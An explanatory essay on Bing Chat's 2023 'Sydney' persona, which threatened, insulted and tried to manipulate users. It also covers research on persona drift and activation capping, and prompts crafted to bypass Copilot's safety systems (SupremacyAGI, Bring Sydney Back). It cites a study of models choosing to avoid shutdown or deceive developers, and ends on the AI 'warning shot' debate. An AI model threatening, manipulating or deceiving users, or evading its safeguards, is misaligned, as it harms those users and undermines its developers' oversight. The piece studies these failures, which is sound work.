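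Role-play's weakness as an explanation is that it fits almost anything. McGregor wrote that the hidden rules, the earlier messages and the statistics of human speech on the internet could explain every reply in the rest of Roose's transcript. They may, but they could also have explained a transcript in which the chatbot stayed polite. ChatGPT's model was presumably trained on text about rogue computers too. Role-play helps predict which characters a model is likely to adopt once it stops playing the assistant, but it is much less useful for predicting how easily the model will stop. Shanahan and colleagues limited their argument to models before RLHF and called its validity after RLHF "unclear". If Branwen was right that Sydney lacked RLHF, Sydney was closer than ChatGPT to the models they described.

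### Reading its own press

Bing added search results to the text the model worked from, so articles about Sydney's outbursts could also shape its later replies. Users posted screenshots of odd replies, journalists wrote articles about them, and Bing could retrieve those articles when another user asked about Sydney. Each round added more text that portrayed Sydney as unstable and hostile to particular people.

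Early testers quickly found that the chatbot could analyze news coverage of itself and often objected to it, Ars Technica reported in a passage reprinted in beSpacific's *AI-powered Bing Chat loses its mind when fed Ars Technica article*. Harrison Dupré's *Bing AI Flies Into Unhinged Rage at Journalist* reports that the chatbot then wrote of Benj Edwards, who wrote the Ars Technica report, "He is the culprit and the enemy." When a Twitter user gave the chatbot a link to Willison's post, it replied that the post was "a fictional story" and that Willison had made up the conversation about the year.

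If finding press coverage of itself was an important cause of the chatbot's behavior, trouble should have clustered around Bing Chat, its rules and the people who had written about it. Much of it did, including O'Brien's conversation and apparently Lazar's. The *Avatar* argument is an exception, since nothing in it called for a search about Bing. So is a complaint from India in November 2022, months before there was any press coverage to find, when the chatbot told a user, "You are either desperate or delusional." This suggests that the hostile replies began before the publicity and that retrieval mostly gave them new targets, though it's unclear which model was answering in India at the time.

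### The reply to von Hagen, piece by piece

Von Hagen's exchange is the best one for seeing how these causes fit together, because it is short and Willison reprinted all of it. Before the model wrote a word of its answer, the document contained roughly the following:

1. **The system prompt.** It described a chatbot with a secret name, "confidential and permanent" rules, and instructions for dealing with people who try to manipulate it.
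2. **Von Hagen's message.** He gave his name, asked for the chatbot's honest opinion of him, and asked whether it was more important to protect its rules "from being changed and manipulated by me" or not to harm him.
3. **Search results.** Bing had searched for his name and for "Bing Chat". It found that he was a student in Munich and that he had tweeted the chatbot's rules.

The exchange can be read as a story in which a man exposes someone's secrets and asks whether he is going to get hurt. Von Hagen himself introduced the words "manipulated" and "harm".

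Most of the reply can be traced to one of these pieces. Von Hagen's biography, down to his 503 Twitter followers, came from the search, as did the charge that he had "hacked my system using prompt injection". The claim that the rules were confidential and permanent came from the system prompt, as did the garbled safety options. His question had asked for the ranking. The rest is the character's attitude. It said that he "may have malicious intentions", that it would not harm him "unless you harm me first", and that it would report him to the authorities. A threatened character might say such things, and someone replying to von Hagen's post, *sydney aka bing found out i tweeted her rules and is pissed*, called the exchange an example of "pattern matching off of science fiction".

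Shanahan and colleagues discuss another recognizable scene, the version in which the chatbot put its own survival first and then said it hoped that it and the user could "co-exist peacefully and respectfully".

Microsoft's two causes explain almost nothing here, because the conversation had only just started and the user had opened with "Hey!". Missing or narrow training does help explain the reply. The story made a threat plausible, but it was equally plausible for the chatbot to say that it had no hard feelings, which is roughly what Thompson got. Training the model to avoid threats would have pushed it strongly toward that milder reply.

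### What researchers have since found inside other models

In 2023 all of this was guesswork, because outsiders could only talk to the system. Researchers have since learned to measure something like a persona inside a model whose parameters they can inspect. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. Researchers treat each list as a point in space and look for directions that correspond to a trait, so that a reply with more of the trait lies farther along the direction.

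*Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) derives directions in a model's activations from descriptions of personality traits such as "evil", sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Adding one of these directions to the activations brings out the corresponding behavior. Marks and colleagues report that training data, system prompts and examples in the conversation can each move a model along the same directions. If that held for Sydney, poor fine-tuning, strange instructions and a heated conversation would all have pushed the model along the same directions, and their effects would have added up. The "evil" direction also breaks down into finer concepts, including "psychological manipulation", "insults" and "conspiracy theories", which also describe the chatbot's conversation with O'Brien.

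*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to the Sydney problem. The researchers had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, each play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts. They collected up to 1,200 answers per character and averaged the activations for each one. The characters differed mainly in how much they resembled the model's ordinary helpful persona, which sat at one end of the scale. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average character to that persona.

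The team then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. In conversations about coding or help with writing, the tested models stayed close to the Assistant end. They drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, even though no one was trying to make them break their rules. The messages that caused the most drift included emotional confessions and demands that the model reflect on itself, such as a complaint that it was "still performing the 'I'm constrained by my training' routine". Roose made very similar demands when he asked for a shadow self and told the chatbot to be "as unfiltered as possible".

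Lu and colleagues' results also suggest that the subject of a conversation matters more than the number of turns, which fits von Hagen's case better than Microsoft's explanation about 15 questions. From the latest user message alone, they could predict much of where the model's next reply would fall on the axis (an R² of 0.53 to 0.77, where 1 would be perfect prediction). The same messages barely predicted the *change* from the model's previous reply (0.10). They concluded that a model's position depends mostly on what the user has just written and less on where it was before. However, users write their messages in response to the conversation so far, so length can still matter indirectly.

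Roose's transcript only partly matches the study's findings. In the study, practical how-to questions pulled the models back toward the Assistant, and Roose's question about garden rakes did get one sensible reply. His question about programming languages should have had the same effect but didn't. Sydney seems to have been harder to pull back than the models in this study.

A character can be far from the Assistant without being malicious. The team tested how often Qwen answered harmful requests after playing a character, and found a moderate correlation with the character's distance from the Assistant (0.39 to 0.52). An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Drift can therefore explain how Sydney stopped being a search assistant, but explaining why it became that particular character still requires the stories, the system prompt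 and the search results.

To check that drift really causes bad behavior, Lu and colleagues intervened on it with a method they call *activation capping*. They changed the activations *h* at certain layers by the rule

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

where *v* is the Assistant Axis, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the model's current position along it, and *τ* is a minimum. If the position is above the minimum, the second factor is zero and nothing changes. If it is below, the rule moves the model back up to the minimum. With the best settings, this cut harmful answers to role-play prompts by nearly 60% with no loss on four tests of ability. It also changed some conversations that look a lot like Roose's. Without capping, Llama told a simulated user who was growing attached to it, "I've never interacted with anyone like you before", and Qwen promised another, "I will be with you forever". With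 capping, both still offered sympathy but suggested that the user also talk to other people.

The main text of *The Assistant Axis* doesn't mention Sydney or Bing, and there are good reasons not to apply its numbers to them. The three models it tested are smaller than the leading commercial ones, and they had no search engine and, in the drift experiment, no system prompt. The simulated users also expressed attachment first, which Roose hadn't done. The general finding that fine-tuning ties a model only loosely to its assistant role probably does apply, since these models drifted despite what was likely far more careful fine-tuning than Sydney's.

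Models differ widely in how soon they drift. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured drift in long coding sessions across 23 models from 10 organizations. Some drifted almost immediately and others after tens of steps, while one barely drifted in tests of up to 1,500 steps. There is no reason to expect a general threshold of 15 questions, though Microsoft may have seen one in its own logs. The drift also shows that coding doesn't keep every model in its role indefinitely, although Lu and colleagues saw models stay steady over 15 turns.

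Milička and Bednářová tested the Sydney persona by asking 12 models for children's fables about animals, many with a hidden message about AI and people. They collected 4,536 texts under three conditions: no system prompt, the original Bing prompt, and a prompt consisting only of "You are Sydney". The Bing prompt made the fables shorter. Claude 3 Opus refused nearly half of the requests under the Bing prompt but played Sydney without restrictions under the three-word prompt. With that same three-word prompt, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote in the original Sydney's repetitive style, although it has none of the original's suspected problems with picking tokens.

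A fable is very different from a threat, and the researchers published the texts for others to study but did not fully analyze them themselves. But the three-word prompt can only work because newer models were trained on text about Sydney. In February 2023, the chatbot had to search the web for coverage of itself.

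## How did Microsoft fix it, and did the fix hold?

Microsoft kept Bing Chat running and changed it almost daily. In 2016, by contrast, it had withdrawn its chatbot Tay within days of launch because Tay was producing racist abuse (Prakash, 2023, *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing*). Users soon became unlikely to encounter Sydney by accident, but those who went looking for it could still find it. By 2024, another company's model could also imitate it.

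### The limits on conversation length

Microsoft first considered milder measures, such as letting users restart a conversation or adjust the chatbot's tone. On 17 February 2023, it limited users to five chat turns per conversation and 50 per day. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, and the software cleared the earlier text so that "the model won't get confused", as Microsoft put it. gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day* reports that in long chats, the model sometimes mixed up its own answers, the search results and the user's questions.

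The cap therefore relied on Microsoft's explanation that long conversations caused the trouble. It did not change the model, which would presumably still have declared its love if conversations had been allowed to run long enough.

Microsoft said that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. But a spokesperson told Prakash that 90% of conversations had fewer than 15 messages. The cap would therefore have cut off at least 10% of conversations, since any with 15 or more messages must have gone past five turns.

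Microsoft began raising the cap after four days. Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing* and *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*, and Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023), describe the later increases.

| Date in 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| March | 10, then 15 | 120, then 150 |
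| 25 March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

By late March, users could again have conversations longer than the 15 questions Microsoft had blamed for Sydney's behavior, and by June they could have conversations twice that long. If length had been the main cause and Microsoft had changed nothing else, Sydney should have come back that spring, but there was no second wave of stories like those of February. Reporters may partly have lost interest, but it seems more likely that Microsoft's other changes had fixed much of the problem.

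### Changes to the instructions and the model

The cap limited the length of the conversation the model was continuing. Microsoft rewrote the system prompt to instruct the chatbot to end a conversation when it disagreed with the user, and to refuse to discuss life, existence or sentience. Bing Chat also started closing conversations when users asked about its feelings.

These rules were based on the idea that certain subjects, and arguments in general, triggered Sydney's behavior. That idea fits the February conversations better than the reasoning behind the cap does. Under the rules, the chatbot would have had to leave the *Avatar* argument soon after the user pointed out the contradiction, and Roose might not have got past his first questions about a shadow self. The rules would have helped von Hagen less, because the chatbot threatened him in its reply to a single question.

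Other safeguards operated outside the model. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), an April description of the company's safety measures, covers *classifiers*, separate programs that flag possibly harmful text in a user's message or the chatbot's reply. When a classifier flagged text, the system could withhold the reply, change the subject or send the user to ordinary search results. Bing Chat already had something like this in February, when Roose saw a list of destructive acts vanish from his screen. Such a classifier can hide a threat after the model has written it, but it doesn't make the model less likely to write another.

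The change most likely to have altered the model itself came at the start of March, when Microsoft let users choose between three conversation styles. Precise gave shorter answers that stuck to search, Creative gave longer and more descriptive ones, and Balanced was in between. Microsoft said in *The new Bing and Edge*, the post that announced the test, that it wanted to give users more control. The choice also made some sense as a response to Microsoft's second explanation, that the model copied the user's tone, since users could now pick a tone directly. But Parakhin's remark about how Microsoft had fine-tuned the styles suggests that they were more than a new setting. If he was right, Microsoft had trained the model further, which is the remedy to expect if poor fine-tuning was the cause.

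In the release notes for the new styles, Microsoft also said it had improved behaviors that made replies "appear defensive or adversarial", but didn't say how. The new styles, the rewritten instructions and the extra training arrived within about two weeks of each other, so outsiders can't tell which helped most.

Microsoft built a way to test its changes. Its experts wrote templates for conversations that might go wrong, and an AI system played the user in them. GPT-4 then labeled the results, following guidelines that the team had refined until GPT-4's labels largely agreed with those of human reviewers. In its April description, Microsoft listed attempts to bypass the rules, harmful content and unsupported claims among the things it measured. It did not list behavior such as sulking or telling a married man that he doesn't love his wife, and it gave no scores for before and after the changes.

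### "Lobotomized"

Many of Bing Chat's early users were furious about the limits. They called the chatbot useless, and some said Microsoft had "lobotomized" it. A few believed that Sydney had been sentient. In the post that raised the cap to six turns, quoted by TipRanks, Microsoft said that many people wanted longer chats back so that they could search more effectively. It also gave some support to users who thought everyone was being restricted because of a few strange conversations, saying that only "a handful of cases" had led to the limits.

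It is difficult to measure how much the limits hurt Microsoft. In March, while the cap was still between six and ten turns, Bing passed 100 million daily users, and Windows Central gave the chatbot much of the credit. The limits clearly didn't stop Bing from growing. But the figure covers all of Bing, including people who never opened the chat mode, and Microsoft was still letting in new people from the waiting list, so it doesn't show how many of the early enthusiasts left.

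The limits most affected people who used the chatbot for "social entertainment", a use that Microsoft said in mid-February it had not "entirely" envisioned. Five turns are enough to compare vacuum cleaners, but not for much of a conversation. A year later, Roose wrote in *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife* that the complaint he heard most often about AI chatbots was that they were too boring.

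### Sydney's return, and Copilot in February 2024

Milička and Bednářová write that within a few weeks Microsoft had changed Bing so that nobody could reach the Sydney persona any more. This is roughly true for normal use of Bing Chat, but some determined users could still reach Sydney after the changes, and Cristiano Giardina built a website, Bring Sydney Back, that turned Bing Chat into Sydney again. This was possible because the new instructions, like the old ones, were text that other text could outweigh.

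The most serious recurrence came in February 2024, three months after Microsoft renamed the chatbot Copilot. Davalos and Bass (2024) reported in *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot* that Copilot told a user who claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder that it didn't "care if you live or die". Colin Fraser, a data scientist, asked Copilot whether he should end it all. It first told him he had a lot to live for, then suggested that perhaps he didn't, and that he might not deserve happiness. In other conversations, described in Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, Copilot called itself SupremacyAGI, demanded that users kneel and threatened them with torture and death.

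Microsoft said these replies came from a small number of prompts "intentionally crafted to bypass our safety systems", and that people using Copilot as intended would not see them. It strengthened its filters and, within days, blocked the prompt that had produced SupremacyAGI. *Microsoft Copilot AI Exploit Causes Threatening and Manipulative Responses* (2024), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, also attributes the threats to a malicious prompt, but its summary is AI-generated and adds little to the press reports.

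Microsoft's description fits SupremacyAGI well, since users had to enter a particular prompt to get it, but it fits Fraser's conversation less well. He denied having done anything "particularly sneaky or tricky", and someone in real distress could ask the same question without meaning to test the filters. Even if Fraser was trying to trick the chatbot, a safety system that checks replies should have stopped the reply before he saw it.

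Some users announced that Sydney was back. The two characters were similar, but Sydney had wanted Roose's love and von Hagen's respect, while SupremacyAGI wanted worship. Copilot may have picked up the manner from text about Sydney, or it may have had a similar weakness and slipped into another stock villain. Either way, after a year of repairs, the model could still switch from a helpful assistant to a hostile character.

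In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, Gwern Branwen concluded that the patches had not "fixed any fundamental issues". That seems right about the blocked prompts and the caps, each of which closed off one route to the behavior. It is less accurate about the extra training, if Microsoft did it, because something made hostility much rarer in the long conversations that Microsoft allowed again from late March.

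On 6 August 2024, Microsoft removed the choice of styles, including Creative mode, which by some accounts had been the last way to reach the model behind Sydney. If Parakhin's remark was accurate, however, that model had already been retrained at least once.

### Sydney in other companies' models

By then, Sydney had also appeared outside Microsoft, as Branwen had predicted in 2023, when the web was filling up with articles, posts and screenshots about Sydney. Branwen argued that any future model trained on them would learn the character, just as models learn about Joe Biden or the Easter Bunny, and that a user could then get the model to play it.

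The best-known example dates from 2 August 2024, when an X user called xlr8harder posted a rant by the base version (the one without fine-tuning) of Llama 3.1 405B, a model Meta had just released. According to Longreads, which excerpted Roose's later article about it, the question was "How do you feel about Kevin Roose these days?" The model replied with several paragraphs of complaint, ending with "I hate Kevin Roose." *AI Gossip* (Krueger and Osler, 2025) quotes its accusation that Roose had made Sydney "feel special and unique" and then manipulated it with "flattery, sympathy or threat".

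In *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?* (The New York Times, 30 August 2024), Roose wrote that readers had been sending him screenshots for months in which chatbots seemed oddly hostile to him. Google's Gemini, for example, wrote that his "focus on sensationalism can sometimes overshadow deeper analysis". Roose thought the models had learned to connect his name with the end of a famous chatbot and "saw me as a threat". Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told him that chatbots are "highly suggestible" and can memorize text posted online.

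Krueger and Osler go further than Roose and argue that the chatbots were gossiping about him. They say that, as far as they know, the models did not get their accusations from people, because people weren't accusing Roose of manipulating Sydney. But Mowshowitz had accused him of it in a headline in February 2023, and so had the chatbot itself in the published transcript. A model trained on the web could have picked up the charge from either.

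Baldur Bjarnason, who writes about web development, took the opposite view, that the rant only showed how people on the internet talk about Roose. That explains the insults but not why the speaker was Sydney. The words "these days" imply that the speaker and Roose have a history, which makes Sydney an obvious candidate when a base model continues the text, even if the model has no grudge against Roose. The rant is good evidence that Llama had learned who Sydney was and how it talked, but it does little to show that Llama was hostile to anyone.

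### Anecdotes and measurements

Screenshots like Roose's can't show how often models behave this way, or whether articles about Sydney are the cause. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which Marks and colleagues cited, measured more broadly how text about AI affects models' behavior. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, changing only the material about AI. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was something a misaligned AI might do, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving its developers.

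The table shows how often the models picked the misaligned action before any fine-tuning. The team had written extra training stories around the first set of questions, which came from articles and similar sources, but not around the second set, which came from textbooks.

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
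| Extra stories about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI clearly helped, and adding good examples helped a great deal more. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. The rise from 45% to 51% looks partly like a move toward guessing, since a model choosing at random would score 50%, and there was no rise on the textbook questions. After fine-tuning, the model trained on extra stories about misbehaving AI chose the misaligned action less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to target with fine-tuning.

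These results don't isolate the effect of text about Sydney, since the filter removed science fiction villains and safety research along with any news about Bing. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said the idea that such text makes models misbehave was still "pretty hypothetical". The experiment gives the idea some support, but mostly for AI-related text as a whole.

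Milička and Bednářová's collection of fables is the closest thing to a test of Sydney in particular. Their evidence that the persona has passed into newer models so far consists of examples, such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet's repetitive phrasing under the prompt "You are Sydney". The persona did not fully carry over, though. When given Bing's original system prompt, the same model replied that it was Claude, not Sydney, but still wrote the fable.

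The collection could support a proper comparison because it includes versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the model families current when Sydney appeared, as well as models trained after Sydney became famous. If the three-word prompt changes the newer models' style much more than the older ones', the articles are a likely cause of the difference.

Branwen's boldest forecast was that Llama 4 would have a stronger Sydney persona than Llama 3.1 because it could also learn from screenshots. The collection can't be used to test this, since its only Llama model is the fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1, not the base version that produced the rant. Branwen also expected Sydney to be present but hard to bring out in commercial models such as ChatGPT and Claude, and predicted that people would dismiss any appearance as the work of the prompt. That objection would often be reasonable, because a model that plays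 Sydney on request shows only that it can imitate the character. Bing Chat acted like Sydney without being asked, with a user who only wanted to see a film.

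## Was it read as a danger sign or as a software defect?

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, thought the problem was a bug. When software has a faulty user interface, he said, "you just go fix the bug and apologize to the customer that triggered it", but this time the result was "one of the most-read stories in New York Times history". Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic* quotes the remark and argues that Roose's article helped start a panic. Others concluded from the same transcripts that AI companies could not control what they were building.

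The two sides disagreed about what Bing Chat's failure implied for later, more capable systems, but they accepted most of the same facts. Hardly anyone thought that the chatbot itself could cause a catastrophe, or that Microsoft had wanted it to threaten people.

### The case for a defect

The argument for Scott's view is that the chatbot did things its makers didn't want, a rival product built on similar technology mostly didn't do them, and they became rare once Microsoft worked on the problem. Arvind Narayanan, who was very critical of Microsoft, gave this view some support. In a passage of the Associated Press article that thezvi reprinted, he pointed out that OpenAI had done a decent job of filtering ChatGPT's toxic replies, and called it "utterly bizarre" that Microsoft had removed those guardrails. Microsoft may never have had them, but in either case his criticism was that the company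 had failed to use a known remedy.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms involving AI, records Bing Chat's first weeks as several failures. *Incident 477* covers the strange long conversations under the heading of hallucination, meaning that a model makes things up. *Incident 503* covers the threats and lists Microsoft and OpenAI among the parties allegedly harmed, along with von Hagen, Lazar and the chatbot's users. For the entry on Bing's factual errors, the editors chose "misinformation" from seven kinds of risk and marked the harm as unintentional.

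These labels fit the defect reading but are weak evidence for it, because a catalog of incidents records what has already gone wrong. An incident report has no obvious place for a forecast, such as the view that Sydney mattered because of what a stronger system might do later.

"Bug" is an awkward label for Sydney because engineers can usually trace a bug to particular lines of code, change them and explain why the fault won't return. Microsoft never published such an account for Sydney, and its public explanation didn't fit several of the best-known conversations. "User interface" is also an odd name for the faulty part, since the chat window worked properly.

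Scott's other remarks also fit poorly with his bug comparison. When Roose interviewed him in February 2023, he called the conversation "part of the learning process" and said that such things would be impossible to discover in the lab. If so, Microsoft had to release the system to find out how it behaved, which is close to what alarmed people. (The complaint from India in November 2022 suggests that it could have found out earlier.) In a podcast released on 10 February, days before the Sydney stories, Scott discussed Tay, the chatbot Microsoft had withdrawn in 2016. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying the lesson was that "we need to really get serious about responsible A.I. safety and ethics". He had taken an earlier chatbot's failure as a reason to change how the company worked, not just to fix a bug and apologize.

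### The case for danger

Connor Leahy, chief executive of the AI safety company Conjecture, put the opposite view bluntly to TIME. "These things are alien," he said, and asked why anyone would expect a "huge pile of math" trained on the whole internet to be normal or understandable.

*Bing's threats are a warning shot*, a newsletter piece from the same weeks, argues that the episode was a danger sign whether or not the chatbot "meant" its threats. (In debates about AI risk, a *warning shot* is an incident that does little harm but persuades people that a larger danger is real.) According to the piece, one of the world's leading technology companies had built an unusually powerful tool, connected it to the web and released it without knowing how it would respond. The model had so many parameters that nobody could determine the exact cause of a given mistake. Further training could make bad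 replies rarer in the situations developers had prepared for, but an unfamiliar prompt could still produce others. The piece warned that companies would go on to build stronger models with the same methods and still not understand them.

Microsoft also had a reason to hurry. *Bing chat is the AI fire alarm* points out that Microsoft, then worth almost $2 trillion, was going after the main source of income of Google, a $1.25 trillion company. With that much at stake, a company might release a model it had doubts about.

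Leahy's word "alien" fits the process that produced Sydney's replies, which is very unlike human thought, but the character was a familiar one, a jealous lover who resented the press. Being unable to predict each reply is also different from being unable to control the system. Nobody could predict ChatGPT's exact replies either, and it rarely threatened anyone. The newsletter piece predicted that language models would never again be as weak or as manageable as they were then. It was clearly right that they would get stronger, but wrong about how manageable they would be in ordinary conversation, where later and much stronger chatbots have mostly behaved better than Sydney.

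A more basic objection is that the threats weren't evidence of any intention to harm. Some critics of Hubinger's collection of examples argued that a language model's words need not match anything going on inside it. If it writes that it is thinking about ways to kill someone, no part of it need be modeling that person or planning anything. Two replies to this are worth taking seriously:

- **The words are still some evidence.** People who make threats are more likely to be dangerous than people who don't, and in 2023 nobody had a principled way to tell when a model was making things up and when it was planning. One of the people who gave this reply would have bet fairly strongly against real threatening intent, but thought it overconfident to say that the words implied nothing at all.
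- **The words might not stay words.** Developers were starting to build systems in which a language model writes a plan and other software carries it out, step by step. In such a system, a model playing a murderer could do the same damage as one that wanted to kill.

The second reply seems stronger because it doesn't require guessing what Sydney "really" wanted. But it is about future products, since Bing Chat could only search and write. Hubinger's claim didn't depend on either reply. He explained that by "misaligned" he meant that the chatbot was behaving in ways Microsoft and OpenAI presumably didn't want. That is hard to dispute, but every serious bug also fits that definition.

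### Karnofsky's "yes and no"

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy, had written at length about how AI might overpower humanity. In *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, he answered "yes and no" to the question of whether Bing Chat's behavior showed the first signs of the risks he had described. He had no access to Bing Chat and relied on tweets and articles.

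He gave three reasons for "no". First, the danger he had written about comes from systems that develop their own goals through ambitious trial and error, with rewards for whatever works. Bing Chat's training probably left little room for that, and his best guess was that it was "acting out a kind of story it's seen before", though he added that this could be dangerous too. Second, he found Branwen's guess plausible that Bing Chat had received less of the training that makes chatbots polite, which might be straightforward to fix. Third, Bing Chat did not "even remotely" seem to pose a risk of global catastrophe itself.

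Karnofsky's "yes" was about the companies, which were racing to build bigger and bigger "digital brains" with very little idea of what was going on inside them. A developer could spend huge sums training a model and then have to speculate about why it was polite or hostile, or good or bad at math. He was most disturbed that nobody had a clear explanation for Sydney. He guessed that if companies kept going this way, they would eventually build systems powerful enough to defeat all of humanity if the systems turned toward that goal. Under market pressure, companies might then release those systems to customers in the same kind of rush.

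Karnofsky's "yes" would still hold even if all of Scott's claims about the bug were true. A company can repair a fault it doesn't understand by trying things until the fault goes away. That is probably good enough for a search assistant, but it is less reassuring for a system that might hide its faults or do serious damage the first time they appear. The argument also needs the premise that future systems will have dangerous goals, and Sydney is no evidence for that on Karnofsky's own account of its training.

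He also expected Bing Chat to become less weird, and worried that this "might even provide false reassurance". Others had the same disagreement in *How good/bad is the new Bing AI for the world*, a discussion on an effective altruism forum. One person thought Sydney was a great lesson, because it threatened and tried to seduce people but couldn't do much to them. Another imagined people later dismissing misaligned AI as "that thing with Bing Chat", a problem someone had already dealt with.

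### Dangers that had little to do with a rogue AI

Some critics thought Sydney had revealed a danger that both camps had missed. Ezra Klein, in a New York Times column of 26 February 2023, thought Roose's transcript showed the system doing its job. Roose had wanted it to get weird, and it responded like the weird AIs in the countless stories it had learned from. Klein asked whom such systems would serve. Because search makes its money from advertising, he expected companies to compete to build chatbots that could persuade people to want what advertisers were selling.

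If Sydney was a bug, the repaired product is a calm and charming Sydney. Klein found that version more worrying, because a chatbot that people like and trust is much better able to influence them. However, the February conversations don't show that Sydney was good at persuasion. Roose did not leave his wife, and the *Avatar* user was not convinced that it was 2022. The chatbot wasn't trying to sell them anything either. Klein was making a prediction about incentives, and the Sydney episode was mostly an occasion to make it.

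McGregor thought "society's greatest danger" was treating the chatbot as a moral agent responsible for its own actions. He wanted people to regard its replies as intended by the company in charge of them. This makes good sense as a rule about responsibility, because otherwise a company can blame the persona, but it can't be literally true, since Microsoft plainly didn't intend its search engine to compare a reporter to Hitler. The rule is also compatible with reading the episode as a danger sign, and McGregor himself hoped for global controls on where people give "such fickle and brittle systems" power.

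Some evidence suggests that people did treat the text as a mind. *Microsoft “lobotomized” AI-powered Bing Chat, and its fans aren’t happy* (2023) describes several tips that readers sent in that week. Some believed they had found a way to read other users' conversations or secret Microsoft documents, and some thought they could help Bing Chat break free of its restrictions. The chatbot had made all of it up. The article concludes that people can form powerful emotional attachments to a program that predicts the next token, and that this might be dangerous in the future.

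Those readers also made the more ordinary mistake of trusting a search engine. People expect Bing to return things that exist. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher whom Klein interviewed, thought language models were badly suited to search because they are trained to produce things that look like facts. A polite chatbot that invents a secret document may do more harm than a hostile one, because people are less likely to share its answers as a joke.

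### What would count as a warning shot?

In August 2024, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted "FREE SYDNEY". Gwern Branwen took this kind of joke as a sign that there would be no warning shots for AI. People say they will start to worry when an AI system tries something harmful and fails, but he argued that such an event is a warning shot only if people interpret it as one. By definition, nothing very bad has happened, so anyone who wants to can call it a minor bug that the company has already patched. He thought the demand for a warning shot was circular in practice, because people are promising to take a risk seriously once something makes them take it seriously.

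Branwen also thought that early attempts at harm would look incompetent, and therefore funny. His example was Andrew Ng, a well-known AI researcher, who had written about his five-year-old daughter trying to fool him at hide-and-seek by getting her little brother to point to the wrong room. Ng heard her whispering the plan. He concluded that abilities develop slowly, and that if AI ever learned to deceive people deliberately, people would see it coming well in advance. Branwen answered that a small child's threats and tricks are funny because nearly all children grow up into moral adults, and nobody has the same assurance about language models. Meanwhile, each harmless incident makes the next one seem more normal, as often happens before industrial accidents.

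People who replied to him tried to define a warning shot without relying on anyone's reaction. One said that a dangerous AI needs both bad behavior and enough ability to cause harm. Everyone already knew about the bad behavior, so the warning shot would be the first convincing case of the ability to cause harm. Another noted that firearms instructors say there is no such thing as a warning shot, and suggested counting only incidents that would have been lethal if the shooter hadn't missed.

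Sydney fails both tests. It behaved badly and made threats, but it had almost no ability to carry them out, and there was no moment when luck saved anyone.

Branwen wasn't persuaded by such definitions, because the events that people remember as warnings are often not the worst ones. His example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which killed no one but caused an enormous backlash, while several more serious nuclear accidents are now obscure. This is a good argument that severity doesn't determine the reaction. But it fits poorly with his claim that there will be no warning shots, since Three Mile Island persuaded a great many people that nuclear power was dangerous despite doing almost no harm. Harmless accidents sometimes do change minds, though it is hard to predict which ones will.

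At least one such forecast predates Sydney. In *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios*, an online discussion begun in 2020, one participant expected that "AI assistants will threaten and manipulate their users", that AI employees would embezzle funds, and that such events would make it clear to most people that there was a serious problem. Within three years, Bing Chat did threaten its users and try to manipulate them. But the problem evidently wasn't clear to Scott, who had a better view of the system than almost anyone. The same participant thought that changing the minds of half of all current skeptics was too high a bar for a warning shot, and doubted that even COVID-19 would change that many skeptics' minds about the risk of far worse pandemics.

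In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Elmore gives a plausible reason why an event might persuade some people and not others. She thinks ChatGPT was a good warning shot because nearly everyone believed, whether or not they had put it into words, that computers couldn't talk like that. When one did, they could feel that they had been wrong. Elmore quit her job in another field and within months founded PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to AI development.

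It is less obvious what belief Sydney contradicted. People who assumed that a large company would know what its product was going to do, or who thought machines threatened people only in films, had reason to be shocked. People who already expected software to be buggy and the internet to be rude could easily see Sydney as another example of both. This may be why Scott and Leahy could both feel that the same replies confirmed their views.

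Mild incidents are easy to laugh off, but a more harmful one wouldn't necessarily be a better warning. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* considers a severe pandemic that someone starts with the help of AI. It might leave governments too busy with the damage to regulate AI, while barely slowing AI development. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is more pessimistic, and describes humanity's reaction to the AI warning signs so far as closer to "no response" than to a bad one.

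### Did later chatbots stop doing it?

The defect reading can be tested. If ordinary care in training is enough to prevent behavior like Sydney's, chatbots from large companies should have stopped showing it once the problem was widely known.

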